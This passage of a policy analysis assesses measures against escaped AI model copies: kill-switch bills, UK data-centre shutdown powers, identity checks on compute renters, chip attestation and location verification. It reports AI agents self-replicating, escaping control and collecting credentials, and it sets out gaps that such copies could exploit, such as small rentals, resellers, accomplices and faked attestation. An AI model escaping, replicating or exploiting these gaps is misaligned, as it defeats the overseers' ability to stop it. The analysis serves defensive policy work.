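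A shutdown rule would do little about an escaped copy. A developer can satisfy such a rule by being able to turn off its own service, as Anthropic did in June 2026. It cannot build a dependable off-switch into the weights, because whoever runs the files also controls the software around them. A switch that worked on other people's machines would have to be in the hardware. The closest proposals are the Chip Security Act, which deals with verifying where chips are, and a planned bill on chip licences from Representative Bill Foster.

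On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. The bill can still go through a committee and an ordinary vote. But the day before Kennedy's request, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Congress had no timetable for voting on any of its main AI bills.

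### The UK amendments

The British proposals are amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security duties of companies that run essential services and extends those duties to data centres. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed the original version in the House of Commons. It would let the government give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs supported the amendment and that the government had not endorsed it.

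Sobel's clause applied only to emergencies involving an AI system "used or deployed by a data centre". The UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* defines this as a system made available to many people in the country or to essential services. An escaped copy that works for itself is not available to anyone, so the clause, read literally, might not have applied to a copy that was attacking the electricity grid from a London data centre.

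The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by 3 June 2026. In the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron proposed a revised version, published in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). The emergency could now involve any AI system "operating from data centres", whether or not it is acting autonomously. The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that the system has helped to compromise an important network, and that this could cause large-scale disruption, damage national security or kill many people.

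This version could reach an escaped copy on rented hardware in Britain. The order would go to the data centre's operator, so it would not matter who had trained the model, who had opened the account, or whether the files were encrypted. It is the only proposal discussed here that clearly grants power over a third party's machine.

However, the Secretary of State could order the shutdown of a single AI system only if it was "deployed on a substantial scale", which the amendment again defines by how many people or essential services can use it. An escaped copy would not qualify, so the minister could only order the whole data centre to shut down. The copy might be using eight chips in a building that also runs a hospital's appointment system. A minister would probably hesitate to shut down the building, and a sensible operator would offer to isolate the one machine instead. The amendment would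 be more useful if it also let ministers order an operator to isolate a single machine.

Regulations under the amendment would also require operators to install whatever they need to carry out a shutdown order, keep a secure channel open to the Secretary of State, and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, operators would have to report on the incident and fix its causes before restarting. These duties may matter more than the power to order a shutdown, because in many emergencies a provider would cooperate anyway if its staff could be reached and knew what to do.

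An operator or AI company that failed to meet these requirements could face up to two years in prison, a fine, or both. If officials suspected such an offence, the regulations could also let them close premises and turn off systems themselves. They would have to give written reasons, and the company could apply to the High Court, which could cancel the measures or award compensation. After ordering a shutdown, the Secretary of State would have seven days to report to Parliament.

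Other amendments by Kidron would have a less direct effect. One would bar AI services that can evade shutdown, copy themselves or acquire computing power to a dangerous extent, and would require the AI Security Institute to approve services before they are available in the UK. This might keep some dangerous models off the market but would not stop a copy that had already escaped. Another would let the communications regulator Ofcom bring a small data centre under the bill if an incident there could seriously affect the economy or daily life. Ofcom would look mainly at the data centre's customers and its links to essential services, so it might still leave out a small data centre full of AI chips.

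In late August 2026, the amendment containing the shutdown clause was waiting for debate in Grand Committee, where the Lords can change a bill only if nobody objects. Even without the amendment, Part 4 of the bill allows the Secretary of State to give directions to regulated companies for national security purposes. A minister could perhaps use such a direction to make a data centre isolate a copy, but the amendment would remove much of the doubt about whether this is allowed. Neither power would help with copies abroad, and all the copies in Palisade's chain were abroad.

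### Breadth, cost and who decides

Paul objected that Kennedy's bill was too broad. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI. Kennedy rejected the committee as another delay and, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*, called his bill imperfect but necessary. The cost and revenue conditions in H.R. 9917 mostly avoid the problem Paul raised, but they also exclude smaller models, which are easier to move and hide.

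Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly enough against a cyberattack. He also expects companies to do only the minimum that the law requires, when they might otherwise have competed on safety. The article adds that heavy safety rules held back the American drone industry. Moran replies in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that AI should keep advancing while people keep the ability to control it. Under the bill, the Secretary would also have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, as well as milder steps such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version.

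Thierer is probably right about speed for escaped copies. His worry about minimum standards is weaker, because OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping its own agents when no law set a standard for it to meet. A modest legal minimum might have led it to act sooner.

Another concern is who would give the order. Under H.R. 9917, the Trump administration would decide when to use the power, which The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* describes as the catch. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that current proposals leave it dangerously unclear who decides, what gets shut off and when that is justified. Lieu argues for the bill on the grounds that it would give the government a clear process as well as the authority to order a shutdown.

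The June order against Anthropic gives Lieu some support, because it relied on export controls, which were meant for something else. H.R. 9917 would at least require a finding that a listed incident had occurred and a report to Congress, and it would provide a route to court. But its triggers are loose. A system that ignores its developer's instructions in any "high-stakes context" could justify an order, and a government that wanted to punish a company might have little difficulty claiming this had happened.

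Supporters can also overstate the bill's reach. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that the bill closes a gap, because no law guarantees that companies can shut down a model that "slips out of human control". But if a model copies itself elsewhere before anyone uses the switch, as Semafor suggested it might, American authorities would still depend on ordinary warrants and the cooperation of whoever owns the machines holding the copy.

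## Identity checks on customers who rent computing power

A takedown or a shutdown order removes an escaped copy from one machine. If the weights survive somewhere, and whoever holds them has money, the copy can run again within hours on a machine rented from another company. US law has no general requirement that cloud providers identify their customers, and many small customers need only an email address and a working payment card to open an account.

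Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a seller to verify its customers' identities and keep records of them. They come from banking. An American bank must identify each customer, find out who really owns a company that opens an account, watch for unusual payments, and report suspicious ones to the Treasury.

### How a scheme would work

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government extend these duties to companies that rent out AI chips. A customer with a large job would have to give its company name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and a list of its directors. It would also have to name its beneficial owners, the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it, and give their dates of birth, home addresses and government identity numbers. The provider would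 check all this against official registers. It would also ask what the computing power was for, in general terms, and whether the customer planned to rent it out again.

The checks would apply once a customer had used a set amount of computing, measured in total operations. Providers can work out this total from the customer's bill. They would get warnings when the customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4, which only a few models had reached at the time, and reviewing the figure regularly.

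Providers would record every job above the threshold, whether they accepted or refused it. They would report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile to the Commerce Department. Warning signs would include being on a US sanctions list, having an unclear source of money, or requesting far more computing power than the most advanced models normally need.

A flagged customer can be refused everywhere only if all providers learn of the problem. Under the proposal, the government could order a provider to stop serving a customer that broke the rules. Export rules could also bar every US provider from selling large amounts of computing power to anyone on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of restricted organisations. Providers would also share information about customers who spread their work over several companies. For this, Egan and Heim recommend private set intersection, a cryptographic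 method that lets two companies compare customer lists and see only the names that appear on both. They also want the government to publish guidance on competition law, so that rivals know what they may tell each other.

The proposal mentions escaped copies only in a footnote. In it, Egan and Heim point out that an AI model behaving like a computer worm might look for more computing power to replicate itself, and that providers should therefore make sure their customers are legitimate legal entities. The rest of the scheme is about training and excludes computing power used for inference.

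### Refusing a copy and tracing its renter

Identity checks could help a recall by stopping a removed copy from renting computing power again, or by showing investigators who rented the machines it was using. These two uses place different requirements on a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme.

Refusing a customer works only if they had to provide something that is hard to replace. Anyone can get a new email address in a minute, but a passport that a provider has matched to a living person is much harder to replace. If other providers refuse the same passport and the same bank account, each new rental needs another person. The checks would only need to turn away two in three attempts to produce the drop from 0.3 to 0.1 new copies a week in the earlier example.

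But refusal is only as good as the least careful provider. A copy that nine companies turn away can still rent from a tenth.

Investigators can sometimes trace a copy even when the identity check has failed. If a real person opened the account for the copy, the police have a name and address. If the identity was stolen, it leads them first to the victim, but the provider's records of payments and login addresses may still point to whoever used it. The same payment account may also turn up at other providers and lead investigators to machines they did not know about. But tracing is slow, particularly across borders, and it does not stop the copy until someone acts on the result. It also depends on the provider having kept records for small customers as well as large ones.

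### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) rule for cloud providers that would have covered small customers. The rule grew out of two presidential orders. In January 2021, President Trump told the department to make providers verify the identity of foreign account holders, because foreign hackers were renting American servers. In October 2023, President Biden told the department to make providers report foreign customers who trained very large AI models, with an initial threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and to make foreign resellers of American cloud services identify their customers too (Heim and Egan, 2023, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*).

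Under the proposed rule, every US company renting out computers over the internet would have needed a written programme for identifying foreign customers. The company would have collected each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means of payment and the network addresses used to log in, and kept these records for two years after the account closed. The department could also have barred providers from serving a particular foreign customer, or customers in a particular country, and so could have made every American provider refuse a flagged customer at once.

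The 10²⁶ threshold applied only to the reports on AI training. The identity checks had no minimum, so a foreign customer renting a single chip would have had to pass them. That made the rule far more useful against escaped copies than Egan and Heim's scheme, but it covered only foreigners. A provider would have had to work out whether each customer was American, with no further checks required on those who were.

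Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. He left his own 2021 order in place, so the department could still have gone ahead with the identity checks. It appears not to have issued a final rule by December 2026.

### The Remote Access Security Act and the November 2026 rule

By then, US officials had turned their attention to Chinese companies. US export rules restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre elsewhere. The Commerce Department had long said in its guidance that renting out computing capacity fell outside the export rules, because the provider does not ship anything to the customer.

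The Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683), which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026, would give the department power over such rentals. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the department could extend existing controls to remote use of an item if it found that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The Office of Senator McCormick (2025) presented the Senate version, S. 3519, as a way to stop "bad actors" from training AI models on American chips. The research institute IAPS objects in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly.

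The bill would let the department write rules requiring providers to check customers' identities, but would not itself require those checks. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that the bank JPMorgan thinks US authorities might have to make Asian cloud providers verify their customers. The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November 2026. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 if Congress has not passed it by then.

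The Commerce Department acted before the Senate did, putting into force a rule on data centres outside the United States on 19 November 2026. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that the data centre gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Companies with a parent based in one of those places also count. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

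The rule imposes identity checks through the chip supply chain. According to the summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. An exporter is expected to keep records of the data centre's checks. If the data centre cannot or will not explain who its customers are, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping the chips.

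The rule may not last in this form, because the department is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and the rule's legal basis is open to question. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a new law to regulate remote access.

### One copy against the thresholds

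An escaped copy needs too little computing power to reach most of these thresholds. A large model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes. A standard server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has about 1,440 gigabytes of memory, so a single rented server can run it.

A B200 can carry out up to 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. Heim and Egan assume that chips reach 40% of their top speed in practice. On that assumption, the calculation for eight chips is:

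8 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 7.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second

At this rate the server would take about 440 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, and the provider would get its 50% warning after 220 years. A model with 27 billion weights fits on one chip, which would take about 3,500 years to reach the same total.

Heim and Egan calculate that a training run of that size, which uses tens of thousands of chips, costs at least $350 million. They also observed in 2023 that anyone who wanted more than 512 accelerators usually had to negotiate with the provider. These customers deal with sales staff who want to know whether they can pay, while someone renting eight chips may never speak to anyone.

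The November 2026 rule uses a different measure, total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A B200 does about 4,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 36,000. The limit is 12 million, or about 333 of these chips. The rule counts capacity rather than accumulated use, so a customer who rented more than that would cross the limit on the first day. But 41 copies of the trillion-weight model, each on its own eight-chip server, would stay under it.

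| Scheme | Whose identity the provider checks | Trigger | One copy on eight B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's proposal | Any customer above the trigger | Roughly GPT-4's training, about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by later estimates | Reaches it after about 90 years |
| Commerce proposal, January 2024 | Foreign customers | None for identity checks; 10²⁶ operations for training reports | Checked from the start if the customer is foreign |
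| Commerce rule, November 2026 | Customers of data centres abroad, mainly to find Chinese ownership | 12 million in total processing performance | Uses 2.4% of the limit |

The November rule may still help investigators by accident. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a limit on computing power supplied to "companies" from the listed countries, which suggests that the companies' use is added together. If so, a data centre needs to know who owns even its small customers to tell whether it is under the limit. Those ownership records would help investigators trace a copy, even though the rule would not have blocked the rental.

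Egan and Heim deliberately exclude small customers from the checks. They argue that a threshold low enough to capture every AI model would collect too much information to be useful and would burden the industry. They also expect almost all customers to be either far above or far below the threshold, which makes large training runs easy to pick out. However, nearly every escaped copy would also fall below the threshold and go unchecked.

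Heim and Egan's later paper recommends some monitoring below the threshold. Every six months, the Commerce Department would collect figures on how much computing power each region of the world was renting. These figures might reveal a surge in demand from China, but a few servers would be too small a share of the total to notice. A large group of copies on one account would be easier to catch. A thousand of the eight-chip servers would pass 10²⁶ operations in just over five months, if the scheme counted inference.

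### Can an AI agent pass the checks?

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks cover the main steps an AI agent would need to take to replicate: getting money and computing power, copying weights out of a developer's network, starting a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running.

Of the five models the institute tested, the best was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups with ten attempts at each task. The models could set up machines at cloud providers and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled to pass KYC checks and to keep copies running reliably. The institute concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of replicating by itself, but that this could change soon if models improved in the weak areas or had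 human help.

In early 2025, identity checks were one of the few obstacles that still held the agents back. This is a good argument for having them, but it applies to old models. In December 2025 the institute reported that success rates on its replication tests had climbed from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. It still thought models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete many steps in a row unnoticed. The overall rate combines very different tasks, so it does not by itself show how much better the models had become at passing identity checks.

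The replication experiments of 2026 don't show whether identity checks would stop escaped AI copies either, because Palisade's agents and the worm from Toronto and Cambridge broke into the machines they used and never had to open an account.

How well an identity check works depends largely on how strict it is. A form that asks for a name and address stops hardly anyone. A provider is harder to satisfy if it compares an identity document with a live person, or calls a company on the number in an official register. An agent's result against one kind of check is little evidence of how it would do against the other.

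### Where the checks do not reach

A person helping the copy can open an account in his own name and pass every check honestly. He might be the thief who took the weights, someone the copy is paying, or someone who believes he is working for an ordinary client. The provider has verified the customer correctly but still doesn't know what is running on the machine. The checks give the provider no reason to refuse him until someone discovers his connection to the copy, but they make him fairly easy to trace, because the records contain his real name. The risk of being found may also deter some accomplices.

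Identity checks don't help when a copy runs on machines that nobody rented, such as a hacked company server or hardware that the copy's operator owns. A copy may also use a stolen password to get into a legitimate customer's account. In that case the provider checked the right person, perhaps years ago, and only a change in how the account is used would reveal the problem.

Small resellers are another gap. A company may rent a thousand chips from a large provider and sell them on by the hour, so the provider knows the reseller but not the reseller's customers. Owners of a few chips also rent them to strangers through online marketplaces, some of which ask renters for very little information. Egan and Heim would have providers investigate anyone a customer sublets computing power to, and the 2024 proposal covered foreign resellers. For a recall to work, such duties would have to apply to every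 seller in the chain, including those with only a few chips.

Small sellers might also ignore the duties if nobody enforced them. Egan and Heim write that American banks largely disregarded their reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, while regulators did not enforce them. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. A regulator would find it harder to enforce rules on hundreds of small computing firms, some of which it may not know about.

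Identity checks have become weaker since 2023 against shell companies, which exist mainly to hide their owners. Egan and Heim expected a new federal requirement to help providers identify those owners, because companies registered in the United States would have to tell the Treasury who controlled them. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so providers now have less information to check a customer's answers against.

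### Objections to checking small customers

Cost is the most obvious objection. Heim and Egan cite an estimate that banks and other financial firms in the United States and Canada spent $56.7 billion preventing financial crime in 2022. They reply that a scheme starting at 10²⁶ operations would affect very few customers, all rich enough to bear the expense. That reply would not apply if the checks started at one server.

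Small customers don't need the full investigation. Egan and Heim suggest a light check for all cloud customers and a thorough one for the largest AI projects. For a recall, even the light check could be limited to customers who rent data-centre accelerators. Egan and Heim believe most cloud use doesn't involve these chips.

The cost of identity checks also looks modest compared with the cost of renting chips. Heim and Egan used a price of $5 per hour for an H100, at which eight chips cost $960 a day. If a basic identity check cost $10, it would add about 1% to the first day's bill. But a student renting one chip for an hour would pay twice as much for the check as for the chip. A rule could exempt very short rentals to spare such customers, but it would then miss some small copies too.

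The privacy objection is more serious. Thousands of companies would hold passport details and home addresses, and some would lose them to hackers. People without accepted identity documents would be unable to rent computing power. A journalist or dissident may have good reasons not to tell a cloud provider who they are. Egan and Heim answer that their scheme would not give providers access to customers' code or data, but this doesn't address the identity records. A specialised company could check the documents and send the provider only a confirmation and a reference number. Police with a warrant could ask that company for the name. Fewer companies would hold the documents, but each would be a more attractive target for hackers.

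Customers may also move to countries without such rules, a risk Heim and Egan acknowledge for any scheme the United States adopts alone. They recommend that it make agreements with other countries that have many data centres and, if needed, threaten to withhold American chips. Chipmakers can apply similar pressure by contract. NDTV Profit reports that Nvidia will no longer sell AI chips to buyers who rent more than half of their graphics processors to Chinese companies. Nvidia could in principle also require its buyers to verify every customer, though it would have less commercial reason to do so.

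A shared refusal list would need safeguards. One mistaken entry could cut a small company off from every provider on the same day, and a person whose identity an escaped copy had stolen could also end up on the list. *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) describes a June 2026 bill that would let providers tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. Such reports could be the start of a refusal list, but suspicion alone should not put a customer on it. Customers would need to be told they were listed and given a quick way to appeal to someone other than the company that reported them.

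## Making chips prove what they run and where they are

A cloud provider that has checked a customer's passport still doesn't know what is running on the rented machine. Through remote attestation, the chip can provide part of this information by sending a distant party a signed report that identifies the chip and the software it has loaded. The recipient doesn't have to take the owner's word for this, because the owner should not be able to forge the chip's signature.

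Today, customers mostly use attestation to check on providers. Before uploading patient records to a rented server, a hospital can check that the server is genuine and has confidential computing turned on. In a recall, a provider or developer would instead ask for a machine's attestation report before giving the machine something it needs.

### How remote attestation works

Nvidia fixes a secret key in each chip at the factory. The chip signs messages with this key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), chips in the H100 generation also have a separate key for attestation, and the verifier follows a chain of certificates from both keys back to Nvidia.

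When the machine starts, the hardware measures the software by computing a hash of each piece as it loads. According to *PAL*M* (2026), the measurements on an H100 cover the boot ROM (the first code the chip runs), the firmware, and whether the chip is in confidential computing mode.

The verifier then sends the chip a random number that nobody has used before. The chip signs its measurements together with that number, which shows that the report is new and not one saved from last month, when the machine was running something else.

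Finally, the verifier checks the signature, the certificates and the number, and compares the measurements with a list of accepted values. For Nvidia's chips, it downloads those values from an Nvidia service that holds a file for each version of the driver and firmware. A verifier can be stricter than Nvidia, for example by rejecting an old driver with a known security flaw.

The accelerator's attestation report covers only the accelerator. *C8s* (2026) explains that an Nvidia chip in confidential mode has to work with a central processor that also supports confidential computing, and that trust in the whole machine depends on that processor. The processor, from Intel or AMD, measures the customer's virtual machine at launch and signs its own report. A verifier needs both reports, since a genuine accelerator provides little assurance if it is attached to an untrustworthy computer.

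NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* lists the H100, the H200, the B200, and the H20 and H800 versions made for China as supporting confidential mode. The list omits the older A100, which many data centres still use. Consumer graphics cards are also outside the scheme. For these cards, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes a substitute method that identifies each card by small differences in its memory timing and needs no key from Nvidia.

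### What the reports leave out

Neither report normally covers the weights. The processor measures what is there when the virtual machine starts, and the inference software usually reads the weights from disk afterwards, as data. If a company running a customer-service chatbot and a thief running a stolen model use the same free inference program, their measurements could be identical.

The inference program could also hash the weights as it loads them and add the result to the report. But a list of banned models would miss altered copies, as hash comparisons do in a takedown, and a list of permitted models would need a new entry every time a customer retrained one. The wider problem is verifying what code a chip is running and where the model and data are, even if someone tries to obscure them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats this problem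 as unsolved. Its proposals cover only the use of thousands of chips for months, so a single eight-chip server would be too small to count.

Attestation could be more useful once a provider suspects a particular customer. The provider could ask the customer to restart the machine with software that reports the model's hash and nothing else. A legitimate company could then show that it was running, say, an unmodified open-weight model, without letting anyone see its data. A refusal would prove little, but with suitable terms of service it would give the provider grounds to suspend the account. If the provider already has strong evidence of an escaped copy, it should isolate the machine and leave it running rather than request a restart.

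A failed check does not stop the chip from running. Someone has to deny the machine something it needs, such as a network connection, a place in a cloud provider's service, or the key to an encrypted file. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network that works this way, renting machines from untrusted owners. It has to detect and remove any machine that leaves its approved confidential state. Removal protects the network's customers, but the owner still has a working machine. Chips that run only with permission would go further, but they need different mechanisms.

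Refusing every machine that fails attestation would also hurt innocent customers. NVIDIA warns that one repair for H100-generation chips, which permanently turns off a faulty memory channel, changes the measurements. Drivers older than r550.127.05 do not recognise the change and report a mismatch, even though nobody has tampered with anything. A failure is therefore a reason for someone to inspect the machine, but probably not a good reason to cut it off automatically.

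### Encrypted weights and attested keys

Attestation is more useful before an escape than after one. A developer can keep a model's weights encrypted and give the key only to machines that pass attestation, so a thief who copies the 1,000-gigabyte file can't read it.

The developer encrypts the weights and puts the key on a separate server. To run the model, a machine starts its approved software and sends its signed reports to the key server. If the reports match the accepted values, the server sends the key in a form that only the protected part of that machine can open. The machine decrypts the weights there and starts answering requests. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the hardware protects the weights in the processor, in the accelerator's memory and on the links between them.

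A stolen password should not be enough to run such a model. This matters because the thief may be an AI agent that collects credentials, as OpenAI's agents did. With attested key release, an agent with an employee's password and a complete copy of the encrypted file would still need an approved machine. The design for untrusted hardware also encrypts whole disks so that nobody can reuse them on another machine.

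The developer also gains some control over copies it has placed with other companies. If it stops releasing the key to a cloud provider, machines already running the model can continue, but they cannot load it again after a restart. This is slow for an emergency, but when a model is spread across several clouds, it is simpler than asking each provider to delete the files.

The scheme protects the weights only where the developer uses it. An approved list is hard to maintain for research, because researchers train, test and alter models, often with experimental software that changes every day. A model that escaped from an unencrypted research cluster would run anywhere, as would one that an insider had copied in readable form. Encrypting the original later would not stop either one. Open-weight models are outside the scheme because their developers want strangers to run them.

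Approved software can also have bugs. Attestation verifies that a machine loaded a certain program but doesn't check whether the program is safe. An agent that found a flaw in the inference software might be able to reach the weights after the machine had decrypted them. A short, carefully reviewed program would lower this risk, but commercial inference software is large and its makers update it often.

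### Physical access and TEE.fail

All of this depends on the secret keys staying inside the hardware. In October 2025, Jalen Chuang, Alex Seto and colleagues, mostly at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, published *TEE.fail*, which showed that someone with physical access to a server can extract keys from Intel's and AMD's confidential computing systems. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, the finding also affects Nvidia's chips, because their attestation relies on the central processor. With the extracted keys, an attacker could make a machine appear to have working protections when it doesn't.

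The processor makers do not plan to treat this as a fault. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix, on the grounds that its product is not meant to resist physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position, as Intel did after two earlier findings of this kind.

Their position is reasonable for the product they sell. Confidential computing protects cloud customers from hackers and curious administrators, in buildings with locked cages and guards. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that chipmakers have traded resistance to physical attack for speed, so customers have to trust the cloud operator to guard the hardware. Microsoft and Google therefore offer confidential computing as a joint product with the chipmakers.

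The consequences for a recall depend on who owns the building. A developer is still well protected if it releases keys only to particular chips in the guarded data centres of providers it knows, because its key server can check each chip's identity as well as its software and refuse unknown machines. A report from a stranger's warehouse is much weaker evidence, because the person with a reason to falsify it can also open the machine's case.

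Better hardware could narrow this gap. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call for tamper protection that can withstand well-resourced attackers, possibly including states. Baker and colleagues expect people to be able to get round chips' verification features until substantial further research is done, and warn that owners may have to replace insecure chips. Existing chips would also stay in use for years after a tamper-resistant one went on sale.

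### Working out where a chip is

Nvidia's standard attestation report does not include the chip's location. The usual proposal for adding it is to time the chip's signed reply to a signal. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the research institute IAPS describes a trusted "landmark" server, at a known place, that sends the signal and waits for a response containing the chip's authenticated identity. Without the signature, there would be no way to tell which computer had replied.

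Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds to come back, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds in each direction:

200 km per ms × 10 ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is therefore no more than 1,000 kilometres from the landmark. It is probably much closer, because cables do not run in straight lines, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign. Each millisecond of such delay adds 100 kilometres to the estimate. A cautious verifier might allow for radio links, which carry signals at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond and would raise the limit to 1,500 kilometres.

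A circle with a radius of 1,000 kilometres covers more than three million square kilometres, nearly the area of India, so the landmark has to be fairly close to the chip to be useful. Suppose an exporter declares that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a landmark in Singapore. A reply within 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 400 kilometres of Singapore, or 600 on the cautious assumption, and rules out China. A reply from Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre. But a reply after 30 milliseconds would be inconclusive, because the chip could be in Shenzhen or in Kuala Lumpur on a slow connection. Officials would have to try again, use another landmark, or send an inspector.

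This is precise enough for export control, which usually depends on which country a chip is in. It is less helpful for finding an escaped copy. If a copy were running on a rented server in Kuala Lumpur, the server's chip would still pass every location check, because it would be where its owner declared it to be.

Location checks could help more with tracking hardware. During a recall, investigators could use an up-to-date register of chips to see which country's authorities to call about a machine, and which chips had stopped responding. Some of those chips would be broken or switched off. But a few hundred accelerators that stopped responding at the same time would justify an inspection, particularly if stolen weights were known to be in the same region.

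### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already sells much of the necessary technology. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that helps data-centre operators monitor the condition of their accelerators. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it at the time as optional and installed by customers themselves. The software estimates where chips are by using their confidential computing features and measuring how long they take to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to start with its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, and was looking for ways to support older chips.

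On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for some customers. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, certain overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI will have to use it to verify which chips they have, and where, for audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia will also visit sites after delivery. The company said the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre accelerators, but O'Gara and colleagues had already described single data centres under construction that would house hundreds of thousands.

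The requirement would be more convincing if it carried a penalty. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what happens to a provider that breaks it. Nvidia could refuse to sell that provider more chips, but it would lose revenue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded in written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026) that no company could stop smuggling alone, and he called for partnership with the government.

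None of this shows which model a chip is running. Fleet Intelligence could still shorten a takedown, because a provider that uses it should be able to say quickly which chips it has and where they are. Many providers can do that from their own records, so the tool would help most with operators whose records are poor or dishonest. So far, Nvidia has required it only of some overseas customers.

Some customers may also distrust the software. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States a backdoor into secure systems. Nvidia denies that they could. Signing a random number reveals very little about a customer's work. A monitoring program that also sends back data on the chip's condition reveals somewhat more, and an outsider cannot easily confirm that it sends nothing else.

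### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would put location checks into American law. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, led the House version with Bill Foster and others. Reports differ on what it would require. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) refers to "location trackers", and The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* refers to location tracking for advanced processors. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists alternatives that involve no tracker.

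The disagreement probably comes from changes to the text. The original House bill, which Congress.wiki reproduces, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that covered chips be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before they were exported or transferred abroad. The department would have had to use techniques that were feasible when the bill became law. The bill required the mechanism to be on the chip itself, but it did not specify how the mechanism should work or require it to track the chip continuously.

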